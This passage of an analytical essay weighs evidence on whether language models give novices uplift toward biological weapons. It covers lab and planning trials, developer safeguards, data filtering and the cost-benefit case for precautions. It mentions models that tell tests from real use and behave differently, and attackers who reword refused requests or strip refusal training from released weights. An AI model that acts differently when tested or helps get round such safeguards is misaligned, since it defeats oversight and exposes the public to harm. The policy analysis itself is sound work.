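Some readers concluded that a lack of practical skill still prevents novices from making a dangerous virus. Others thought the models had not been good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested both explanations on one of the tasks. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models.

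The task began with choosing materials, which participants could do at a computer, and ended with work at the bench. Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. Only 29 ended up with the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Dividing the 12 by 56 gives a completion rate of 21%, which makes failure at the bench look more common than it was.

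The models had often given the wrong advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. The final completion of this task was also the one exception among Hong's 22 steps.

The reanalysis makes it likely that a new trial would find more uplift, but it does not measure how much more. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been the most careful participants, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with good advice. A 2026 model's correct answer to a 2025 question also does not show that the model would help people do the lab work.

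Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), another group from SecureBio, question how much protection inexperience ever gave, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Hong's results give this some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. If novices can learn the basics from the internet alone, they are more dangerous than people assumed, but less of the danger is due to AI.

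Smaller laboratory studies add little to this. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory attempted a harmless three-day task, five with ChatGPT o1 and five with the internet alone. Three of the five with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, chance would still have favoured the AI group by at least that much about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without it had finished. Anthropic ran a laboratory study in 2024 and found no evidence that Claude helped, but Hong and colleagues describe the earlier studies as tiny or short.

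### Plans and computer-based tasks

Results differ when the task is planning rather than laboratory work. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Some had only the internet, and others had a Claude model with its usual protections switched off. Those who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer of the errors that expert graders considered important. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic reported average scores of 63% with that model and 25% with the internet alone, a ratio of about 2.5. Each group was very small, and Anthropic designed, ran and reported the trial itself.

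*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides outside evidence in the same direction. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Ten people without scientific backgrounds worked through hard written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who could program, usually did one longer task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

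Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI, at just over 17% compared with about 5% without it. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87.

On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it. Experts using the internet scored 31%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, however, because they had plenty of time and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Only ten people answered the written questions, so a few unusually able ones could have affected the result.

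AI made no difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, for which the researchers had given everyone the key paper. On the other sets, part of the uplift may have come from AI helping people find the right source. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that uplift could grow as people learn when to trust a model, even if the models stay the same.

Developers also test models on such questions without any human participants. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares 13 models whose weights anyone can download. Every model scored at least 48% on a set of questions about human pathogens, on which the median expert scores below 31%. Reflection AI's own Beam scored highest, at 61%. Reflection AI cautions, about a similar test, that answering questions well does not establish that a model improves anyone's laboratory work.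 Hong's trial is the strongest evidence for that caution, because the models it tested had also done very well on such questions.

### Where measured uplift is low

Measured uplift was low when novices used mid-2025 models for laboratory work, but not when they used the same models to answer difficult questions or write plans. Citing only Hong's 5.2% or only Zhang's 4.16 leaves out half of the evidence.

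How much a model's answers help depends on what stops people from making weapons. If most would-be attackers fail for lack of practical skill, better answers will not help them much. They could help a trained biologist who has practical skill but lacks specialist knowledge of pathogens. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, which novices often can't. But the laboratory trials by Hong and by Romero-Severson recruited only novices, and the best-known trial that included experts used GPT-4, released in 2023.

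Developers have also released several new generations of models since mid-2025, and by early November 2026 nobody had published a laboratory trial of novices using any of them. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, considers chatbots' effect on today's risk relatively limited and is more concerned about specialised models trained on genetic data, according to Enikos's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis. The trials of novices did not measure what a state laboratory could do with such a model.

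### What the developers decided

Anthropic and OpenAI both adopted stronger safeguards before they had proof that they needed them. Each company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. For both companies, the threshold at issue here concerns help for people with limited expertise.

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4, though it said it had not established whether the model needed them. Its policy requires these protections if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The higher scores in Anthropic's planning trial were one reason it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed them. The company had begun preparing the protections while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7,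 did not require them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They include stronger defences against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse, run programs and carry out tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI classed as having "High" capability for biological risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI defines that level as being able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this, but was treating it as High as a precaution. The following month it gave the same reason for treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

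AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outsider's reading of the evidence, points out that the agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests as older models such as o3. OpenAI had not classed o3 as High, so the test scores alone do not explain the change in classification. Either the company became more cautious, or it thought the agent's ability to act made the same knowledge more dangerous.

By June 2026 Anthropic was making a stronger claim about a different group of users. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached a further threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

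Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" in November, a more relaxed conclusion based on a different comparison. A Limited rating means that the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open models, several of which did about as well as Beam on the same tests. A model could give a novice much more help than the internet does and still be rated Limited, as long as a rival's model gives similar help. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total risk keeps growing.

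Outsiders have confirmed some of this. Zhang and colleagues found large gains on computer-based tasks with models from three developers, and anyone with access to SecureBio's questions can check how much a model knows. Nobody outside the companies has shown that a model enables a novice to make a weapon. Hong's participants could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, but the trial neither demonstrated nor ruled out such help. Anthropic also works with the American and British government institutes that test AI models, but that cooperation is not a published result that others can examine. No public trial comparable to Hong's supports Anthropic's claim about well-resourced actors.

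### Whether safeguards could have produced the low figures

If safeguards were on during a trial, a low result might only show that they worked, and anyone who took it as proof that the model was harmless would be repeating the councillor's mistake. So it matters whether each model's safeguards were on when people used it.

| Trial | Safeguards during the trial | Could they have lowered the result? |
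|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Apparently on | Yes |
| OpenAI, with GPT-4 | Off for the biologists, on for the students | Only for the students |
| Anthropic's planning trial | Off | Only if the training data had been filtered |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Apparently on | Hardly, since the task was harmless |
| Zhang and colleagues | On | Yes, so the true uplift may be higher |
| Hong and colleagues | Classifiers off | Hardly, since the tasks were harmless |

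In OpenAI's study, the biologists gained more than the students. They had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, but they also knew more biology, so the study can't show which made the difference.

Zhang's participants with AI used models with ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of them gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. The researchers inferred this from what people wrote, and someone who received a vague answer may not have known that a safeguard was the cause. Some models refused parts of one task. Still, novices with AI were more than three times as accurate as those without it, so the safeguards were clearly not hiding most of the uplift on these questions.

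Hong's low figures are the most cited, and safeguards probably had very little effect on them. The developers had switched off the classifiers. The models may still have had their training to refuse dangerous requests, but the tasks contained nothing for them to refuse. Participants struggled with models that readily gave wrong answers, and did not complain about refusals.

Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it, and this safeguard can remain even when they switch off all the others. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several fairly small models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models were no worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of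 words) of text about biological threats, which was far less effective than it was on models protected by other methods.

A trial of a model trained on filtered data could therefore be falsely reassuring. The developer might turn off the classifiers, find little uplift and conclude that the danger was exaggerated, when the filtering had caused the result. To find out whether it had, someone would have to train a second model on the unfiltered data and run the same trial with it. O'Brien and colleagues could do this because their models were small. Training a leading model again for the comparison would be very expensive.

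This could have happened to a small extent in Hong's trial. Participants could use models from the GPT-4 series, and OpenAI wrote when it released its open models in August 2025 that it had reused filters for hazardous biological knowledge from GPT-4o. But such filters target dangerous material, and the participants needed help with routine techniques that ordinary textbooks explain. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question. In most trials the participants had internet access while using the model, so they could look up such information and give it to the model.

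Filtering is more likely to matter for plans and pathogen questions, because the missing text would be directly relevant. Yet those trials and tests produced the high results. Beam's 61% probably has nothing to do with a lack of biological filtering in its rivals, but it suggests how much a model learns by default. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, and plans to add filters for particular harms.

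### Few incidents are a different matter

The number of AI-assisted biological attacks depends not only on uplift but also on how many people want to carry one out, what else stops them, and whether safeguards or the police get in their way. The fact that none has occurred therefore doesn't measure uplift, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that uplift is low. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* more carefully makes the narrower claim that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, but this doesn't measure uplift either.

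Attacks are so rare that we would learn little from their absence even if nobody had built any safeguards. Suppose someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years, 5% of attempts succeed, and AI doubles that success rate to 10%. The chance of three years without a successful attack falls only from 98.5% to 97%. By Bayes' rule, a person who had thought it 50% likely that AI had doubled the success rate should think it 49.6% likely after those three years. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar answer.

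A low number of attacks is not real evidence against the threat, because precautions may have prevented them. A trial with safeguards switched off avoids this problem by testing the model without those precautions, and it can produce dozens of successes and failures in a few weeks. If the trial used a current model trained on unfiltered data and had enough participants, a finding that the model helped them little would be real evidence against the threat.

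Blocked requests are just as hard to interpret. Último Segundo reports that Anthropic stopped several attempts this year by scientists to use its models for research that could have contributed to biological weapons, and Enikos adds that some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories. These cases show that people with training and resources ask models for this kind of help, but not that Anthropic prevented a weapon. The scientists may have had a legitimate purpose or found the same help elsewhere, and we can't tell without knowing what they did next.

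## Whether safeguards are justified while measured uplift is low

Anthropic and OpenAI switched on stronger safeguards before anyone had shown that their models could help a novice make a weapon. Whether they were right depends partly on how likely a catastrophic attack is and how much AI adds to that likelihood. Nobody knows either figure, and uplift trials measure only part of the second, so the case for early safeguards must also rest on other grounds.

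### The argument for acting early

The case for safeguards while measured uplift is low has five premises: AI models are becoming more capable, safeguards take time to build, the worst loss would be very large, some steps are irreversible, and the burden of safeguards is bearable. Different premises support different safeguards, so someone who rejects one premise need not reject every precaution.

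Much of the evidence on capability appears in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce. It reports that leading models match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Researchers have also used a model trained on biological data to generate a new virus, though it infects only bacteria. In April 2026 an international group of experts warned that AI was reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

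The same review of governance lists the evidence on catastrophic risks as mainly capability tests and expert opinion, but a high test score doesn't show that a model would help someone carry out an attack. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models with excellent scores gave novices bad advice. This is a serious objection to any claim about how dangerous a particular model is, but a much weaker objection to the premise, which is only that next year's models will know more biology than this year's.

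Some safeguards take much longer to build than others. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model. Bengio and colleagues report that developers could improve the security of weights in some ways quickly, but that securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. A classifier takes far less time. A developer could build and test one, then leave it switched off, much as Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have stored the 1976 vaccine until they knew whether they needed it.

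A long lead time is a reason to prepare safeguards early, but not necessarily to use them early. Waiting to use them is safe only if the developer will notice when a model becomes dangerous. Noticing is getting harder because models can now often tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

The obvious comparison for the size of the loss is COVID-19, which the International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 would cost the world more than $12 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. Past biological attacks did far less harm. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet it killed nobody with the anthrax and botulinum toxin it tried to make in the 1990s. An attack could cause a trillion dollars in losses because some pathogens spread from person to person, but most attacks would cause far less.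 A calculation that assumes a trillion-dollar loss must therefore use the probability of a loss that large, not the much higher probability of an attack of any size.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible step. Even if hosting sites remove the files, people keep the copies they have already downloaded, and users can strip out the model's training to refuse harmful requests. With a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service, the developer can correct a mistake the same day. Suppose that delaying the release of weights for a year would cost $50 million in lost benefits, and that tests during that year would have a 1% chance of uncovering a danger with an expected cost of $10 billion. Waiting would then save $100 million on average, which is more than the delay would cost.

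Openness has large benefits too. Researchers can study a model whose weights they hold, and people can adapt it to languages that big companies neglect. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. And if an equally capable model is already public, withholding another protects very little. The premise about irreversible steps is a reason to be cautious about releasing weights and to guard them against theft, but it has almost no bearing on refusals in a closed chatbot.

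Anthropic researchers reported in early 2025 that a set of classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, that would be an extra $237 million. Companies can reduce this cost by running the full check only on requests that look dangerous. Filtering the training data adds little to running costs, though Bengio and colleagues warn that it may remove useful abilities along with harmful ones.

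### What the prevention paradox adds

None of these premises depends on the prevention paradox. The paradox helps rebut the argument that a threat must have been invented because nothing happened, but rebutting that argument does not provide evidence that a threat exists.

Heeded warnings include both prevented harms and false alarms, so grouping a new warning with them doesn't show which kind it is. Pointing out that people also laughed at Y2K therefore doesn't answer sceptics of AI risk. People also criticised the vaccination campaign of 1976, and they were right that the feared pandemic did not come.

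Defenders of safeguards also can't use the paradox to dismiss Hong's low figures, because safeguards probably had very little effect on them. The paradox will matter more later, if several years pass without an attack and someone cites that as a reason to remove the safeguards. Those years wouldn't prove that a company's safeguards had worked either, since there might have been no attack without them.

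### The break-even probability

Let C be the yearly cost of a safeguard, L the loss in a catastrophe, and p the yearly probability of catastrophe that AI adds. Let e be the share of that added probability which the safeguard removes. On average the safeguard saves e × p × L a year, so it pays for itself when that product equals C. Rearranging gives the break-even probability:

p = C ÷ (eL)

Suppose C is $100 million, L is $1 trillion and e is 0.3. Then p is $100 million ÷ $300 billion, or about 1 in 3,000 a year. If AI adds more than that to the yearly risk, the safeguard is worth its cost.

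To compare this threshold with the trials, we need to know how likely the catastrophe would be without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year and that AI multiplies it by 1.4, which is roughly Hong's combined estimate for success at a typical task. AI then adds 0.4 in 1,000, or 1 in 2,500, which is just above the break-even point. The safeguard would save $120 million a year on average and cost $100 million.

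Hong's range for that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62. At 0.74, AI makes success less likely, so there is no added risk to remove and the $100 million is wasted. At 2.62, AI adds 1.62 in 1,000, or about 1 in 600, to the chance of success, and the safeguard saves $486 million. The safeguard breaks even at a multiplier of 1.33, well inside the range, so the trial doesn't settle whether it is justified.

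Changing the baseline has an even larger effect, as the average yearly savings show.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe without AI | Multiplier 0.74 | Multiplier 1.4 | Multiplier 2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | None | $12 million | $49 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | $120 million | $486 million |
| 1 in 100 | None | $1.2 billion | $4.9 billion |

History does little to narrow the baseline. Fifty years without a trillion-dollar biological attack would be unlikely if the yearly chance were above about 6%, but is consistent with any of the three rows. Two people could therefore agree about every detail of Hong's trial, and their estimates of a safeguard's value could still differ a hundredfold.

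The multiplier is also much less certain than it looks, because AI's help with a laboratory task may not raise the probability of an attack by the same factor. If an attack required five independent steps and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be 5.4 times as likely to succeed. If most attackers fail because they can't get the materials, and AI does not help with that, the multiplier would be close to 1 however good its laboratory advice was. Hong's participants were also ordinary novices who wanted to do well in a study. People who plan attacks may be more persistent or less competent, and more of them may try if they believe AI will help.

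The value of e is another guess. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests about biological weapons. But e could be lower than 0.98 because an attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If each rewording had an independent 2% chance of getting through, 50 attempts would give him a 64% chance of at least one answer. However, one answer is not enough to build a weapon, and a developer that sees repeated blocked requests can close the account.

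The formula is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding who is right. A critic who thinks the safeguards are a waste must believe either that the baseline is low, that AI adds little to it, that the safeguards don't work, or that they cost more than $100 million. Each belief calls for different evidence, and only the second is about uplift.

### When the possible loss is enormous

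One worry about the formula is that an advocate could use it to defend almost any restriction by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. If the loss L were $1,000 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the break-even probability would fall to about 1 in 3 million a year, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a risk of 1 in 3 million from one of 1 in 300 million.

Part of the answer is that p and L are not independent, because p is the chance of a loss of size L and should fall as L grows. An attack that causes a thousand times the loss may be more than a thousand times less likely, in which case it adds less to the expected loss than the smaller attack does. Tiny probabilities can also count against safeguards. A refused question might, improbably, have led to a drug that stops a natural pandemic, and an advocate of safeguards who counts far-fetched catastrophes must include such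 benefits as well.

Such replies don't completely remove the difficulty, since some disasters are both improbable and enormous. But a sensible council can refuse to base a decision on a number that no observation could support. The $1 trillion example passes this test better than the $1,000 trillion one. Engineers routinely plan for rare events, and some British dams have to withstand a flood expected once in 10,000 years. But engineers can estimate the size of such a flood from long records of rainfall and rivers, and nobody has such records for engineered epidemics.

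The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which criticized the precautionary principle. A mild version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A strong version requires action against any possible serious harm, whatever the cost and however weak the evidence. Sunstein argued that the strong version is useless because precautions carry risks too. For example, delaying a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with their disease, so the strong version, applied consistently, would forbid both approving the drug and delaying it.

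The five-premise argument is closer to the Rio version because it includes cost, but Sunstein's point still applies to it. A safeguard that refuses questions about dangerous viruses may slow down research on vaccines against them. Suppose the developer overlooked this harm, and it averages $50 million a year. The safeguard's true cost is then $150 million, the break-even probability rises to 1 in 2,000, and the 1 in 2,500 from the worked example is no longer enough to justify it. Sunstein still supported special precautions against catastrophes where nobody can assign probabilities, as long as the people taking the precautions consider what those precautions might cause.

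### Who pays, and who gains from alarm

Most people who ask a model about dangerous pathogens are students, doctors and scientists with good reasons. Suppose a model receives 10 million such questions a year, 10 of them from would-be attackers, and a very good classifier blocks all 10 along with 0.4% of the rest. It would block about 40,000 legitimate questions, or 4,000 for every attacker. If each blocked question took up half an hour of a scientist's time, valued at $100 an hour, the total loss would be only $2 million. The larger loss, which is much harder to estimate, is from projects that researchers never start because the model won't discuss them.

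Some developers reduce the burden of safeguards on legitimate users by giving vetted organisations fuller access. This suits large universities and drug companies, but it is less helpful to students, or to small laboratories in poor countries that have no one to vouch for them, even though they may have the fewest colleagues to ask instead.

Critics also point out that AI companies benefit from alarm. A developer that calls its product too powerful to release is advertising its power, and expensive safety rules would be hardest on smaller rivals. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned that an adversary could use superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to design a biological weapon, and his company is trying to build superintelligence. Financial interest makes suspicion reasonable here, as it did with consultants who sold Y2K repairs and scientists who advised the World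 Health Organization while taking money from drug companies.

But the companies also have reasons to play down the danger. Safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and written evidence of a known risk can lose a company a lawsuit. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a legal website that warns companies about emails in which engineers record possible defects. Because the incentives run in both directions, we can't judge much from a company's motives about whether its warning is true. Results from outsiders, such as the trials by Zhang and by Hong, are better evidence.

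### Warnings since GPT-2

Sceptics have heard this kind of warning before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

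Sceptics usually infer from a lack of harm that a warning was a false alarm, and here that inference is sound. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for only nine months, after which anyone could use it, and no surge in harm followed. The precaution can't explain why harm stayed low after it ended. The warning about GPT-2 itself was therefore largely a false alarm, unless nine months' notice changed how the world dealt with fake text, and there is little evidence that it did.

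Even so, OpenAI was right about what people would do with such models, though wrong about which model would let them do it. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although nobody has good figures for how common it is. OpenAI's mistake is a good reason to doubt a developer's sense of timing, but a weaker reason to doubt that the danger will ever arrive.

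If a company gave the same warning about every new model, its warnings would have a likelihood ratio of one and people could safely ignore them. Anthropic and OpenAI each released earlier models without the stronger protections before deciding that a later one might need them, so their later warnings carry some information. The warnings would be more informative if the companies' tests had clearly separated the models that got the stronger protections from those that didn't, but OpenAI's tests did not.

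### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case for spending the effort elsewhere. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they proposed resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they object to interventions that restrict people before any harm has appeared, place the burden on toolmakers instead of criminals, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

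Kapoor and Narayanan also object on practical grounds that restriction gains very little time. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to make, whereas the basic techniques for building AI are widely known. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and those that anyone can use at a few months at most, while Bengio and colleagues put the gap for open models at up to about a year. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, a government would have to control which models people may publish, and then perhaps which research.

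A short lead can change the result of the break-even formula. If a safeguard removes 30% of the added risk, but only for the four months until attackers can get an equally capable open model, then e averaged over a year falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The saving falls from $120 million to $40 million, well below the $100 million annual cost. But if the company drops the safeguard after four months, it will have spent only about $33 million, which is less than the saving. A short lead is therefore a reason to review safeguards often, but not necessarily a reason to do without them. However, if every company drops its safeguards as soon as a rival does, no company will keep any.

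For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on what an attacker needs after getting advice. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders better, and governments could track access to dangerous materials. Unlike a classifier, these measures also protect against attackers who never use an AI model. In the worked example, a screening programme that removed 10% of the whole risk of 1.4 in 1,000 would save $140 million a year, compared with $120 million for a classifier that removed 30% of AI's contribution. If AI added nothing to the risk, screening would still save $100 million a year, while the classifier would save nothing.

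Low measured uplift is therefore a much better argument for resilience than for doing nothing. As with other precautions, people must pay for resilience before they know whether it works, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most resilience measures are against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have been bad at providing resilience, since it requires money, legislation and cooperation between agencies. A developer can switch on a classifier without waiting for governments to act.

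They also object to heavy-handed government rather than to every safeguard. They consider voluntary testing before release a mild measure, and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, at least against cyberattacks. A company that decides its own product will refuse certain questions has not bypassed democracy. Anthropic could accept their argument and still keep its classifiers on, though it would have reason to doubt that the classifiers will help much for long.

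### How much evidence a policy needs

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A group of academics wrote that year that risks should meet a high standard of evidence to justify highly committal policies. Narayanan and Kapoor had doubted that anyone could meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from very advanced AI, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

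Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent people from collecting that evidence. They separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. Uncertainty may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on a type of model, but it is a reason to hurry with process rules that make developers register large models, assess their risks, report incidents and allow outside checks, because these produce the missing evidence.

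Casper and colleagues also distrust the demand for more evidence because tobacco companies and fossil fuel producers spent decades calling for more research before anyone acted, and they worry that the same tactic will be used in AI. They complain that five of the seventeen academics who wrote the article had industry ties that it did not list. The article later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't refute the article. The historical examples are also selective, because the people who asked for delay turned out to be wrong in both. Asking for more evidence would have been right in 1976, before 40 million Americans were vaccinated.

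A safe record is limited evidence that a risk is low. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Nine successes would be unlikely if the failure rate were above about 28% a flight, but they do little to rule out lower rates. Engineers had better evidence from the damaged seals they had found after earlier shuttle flights. For AI, the equivalent would be incident reports and trials with current models, which process rules are supposed to produce.

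Process rules can do more harm than Casper and colleagues suggest when they describe the downside of registration as some unnecessary paperwork. Before 2000, auditors asked only for certificates, but this led firms to replace equipment that had never contained a clock. An AI rule could have the same effect if insurers or customers began to treat a routine risk assessment as proof of danger.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted, argues that policymakers should consider predictions as well as observed harms. It says that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. That is true, but physicists had an excellent theory of nuclear explosions, and they tested a bomb in the desert before using one. The energy industry is a fairer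 comparison, because oil companies' own climate models later proved reasonably accurate, but researchers have no model of biological attacks with a comparable record.

Bommasani and colleagues also argue that chances to set good rules do not last. The early internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a student's worm spread to 5–10% of all connected computers within a day, and by the time the internet became commercial its weaknesses were hard to remove. Kapoor and Narayanan draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that people coped with worms by patching software and rewarding those who found faults, without restricting computers. Both accounts are plausible for the internet, but the second transfers badly to biology because nobody can deliver a vaccine to a million people overnight, as a company can with a software patch.

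The scholars write that the harm from inaction would be extremely high if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but they are uncertain whether those fears are correct. This claim concerns L and leaves p open. Bengio and colleagues call the same problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed. They don't recommend a way to resolve it.

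It is reasonable to require more evidence for measures that are more expensive or harder to undo. Reporting rules and tests before release require little evidence, and that evidence already exists. Narrow classifiers on closed models require somewhat more. They are reasonable if the baseline is around 1 in 1,000 or higher, and a developer can relax them if better trials show that they are pointless. Before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, a developer should at least test whether retraining can make it dangerous, as OpenAI did with its open models in 2025. The uplift measured so far does not justify a general ban on open models, which would be expensive and would take away tools that many researchers depend on.

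### Y2K, ozone or influenza

The 2009 vaccine orders are the closest of the three historical cases to AI safeguards. Ministers had to order vaccines before they knew how severe the virus was, and the signal that triggered their contracts did not measure severity. A developer's capability threshold has a similar weakness, because it measures what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to use it for an attack. In both cases, the right response to evidence that the threat is smaller than feared is to scale back, as governments did when they cancelled part of their orders.

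The comparison with the 2009 influenza pandemic fails because the severity of that virus became clear quickly. By the autumn of 2009, doctors had seen enough patients to know that it was usually mild. There are no comparable cases of AI-assisted attacks to count, and developers replace their models every few months. The models in Hong's trial were out of date by the time the results appeared.

People who favour early action prefer to cite the ozone layer. The first restrictions on CFCs came before anyone had detected the damage, and the most reassuring estimates turned out to be wrong. Published model weights, like released CFCs, cannot be recalled. But governments dealing with CFCs knew which gases were responsible, could measure the harm as it grew, and had only a few manufacturers to regulate. AI uplift in biology has produced nothing as clear as the ozone hole, so people should not warn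 about it with the certainty that atmospheric chemistry allowed.

Y2K appeals more to sceptics, and it does show how a real fault in some systems can lead to pointless work on others. A chatbot's refusal to explain an ordinary textbook method is as pointless as a Y2K compliance report for a calculator. Waiting for a failure before fixing it even works for some AI faults, because a developer who learns of a trick that gets past a closed model's refusals can often block it within days. Waiting would be a terrible policy for an epidemic, which keeps spreading while people look for a fix. Engineers could also test for the Y2K fault by turning a clock forward, whereas nobody may run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

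None of the three comparisons includes an attacker who can look for the weakest defense. Ozone depletion and the Y2K bug could not seek out the places with the least protection, but a person planning an attack can try several AI models and use whichever one answers. In that respect AI safeguards are more like airport security, where the easiest way around a new check limits how much protection it adds.

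## How to state a warning so that it can be judged fairly later

If no AI-assisted attack happens, people will argue about whether the safeguards were needed, as they still argue about Y2K. People who give warnings can make such arguments easier to settle by wording their warnings carefully and keeping records. Experiments support some of the proposed practices, but most have only arguments behind them.

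### Practices that experiments support

Stating a probability helps people act on a warning as well as judge it. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, participants who saw both the chance of a freeze and the forecast temperature followed the advice more often and made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature.

A probability also lets others judge a forecaster's accuracy, although only over many forecasts. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower scores are better. If the engineer gives his dam a 5% chance of bursting within ten years and it holds, he scores 0.0025. Someone who said 1% would also score well, so one dam gives little evidence of which forecast was better. If he gives 5% for each of 200 similar dams, about ten should burst, and if none does, he was almost certainly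 exaggerating. He also has to give a date, because a forecast without one can never be proved wrong.

Few people can forecast 200 catastrophes, but someone who issues warnings can build a forecasting record on smaller questions that are answered every year, such as how well the next AI model will do on a laboratory test.

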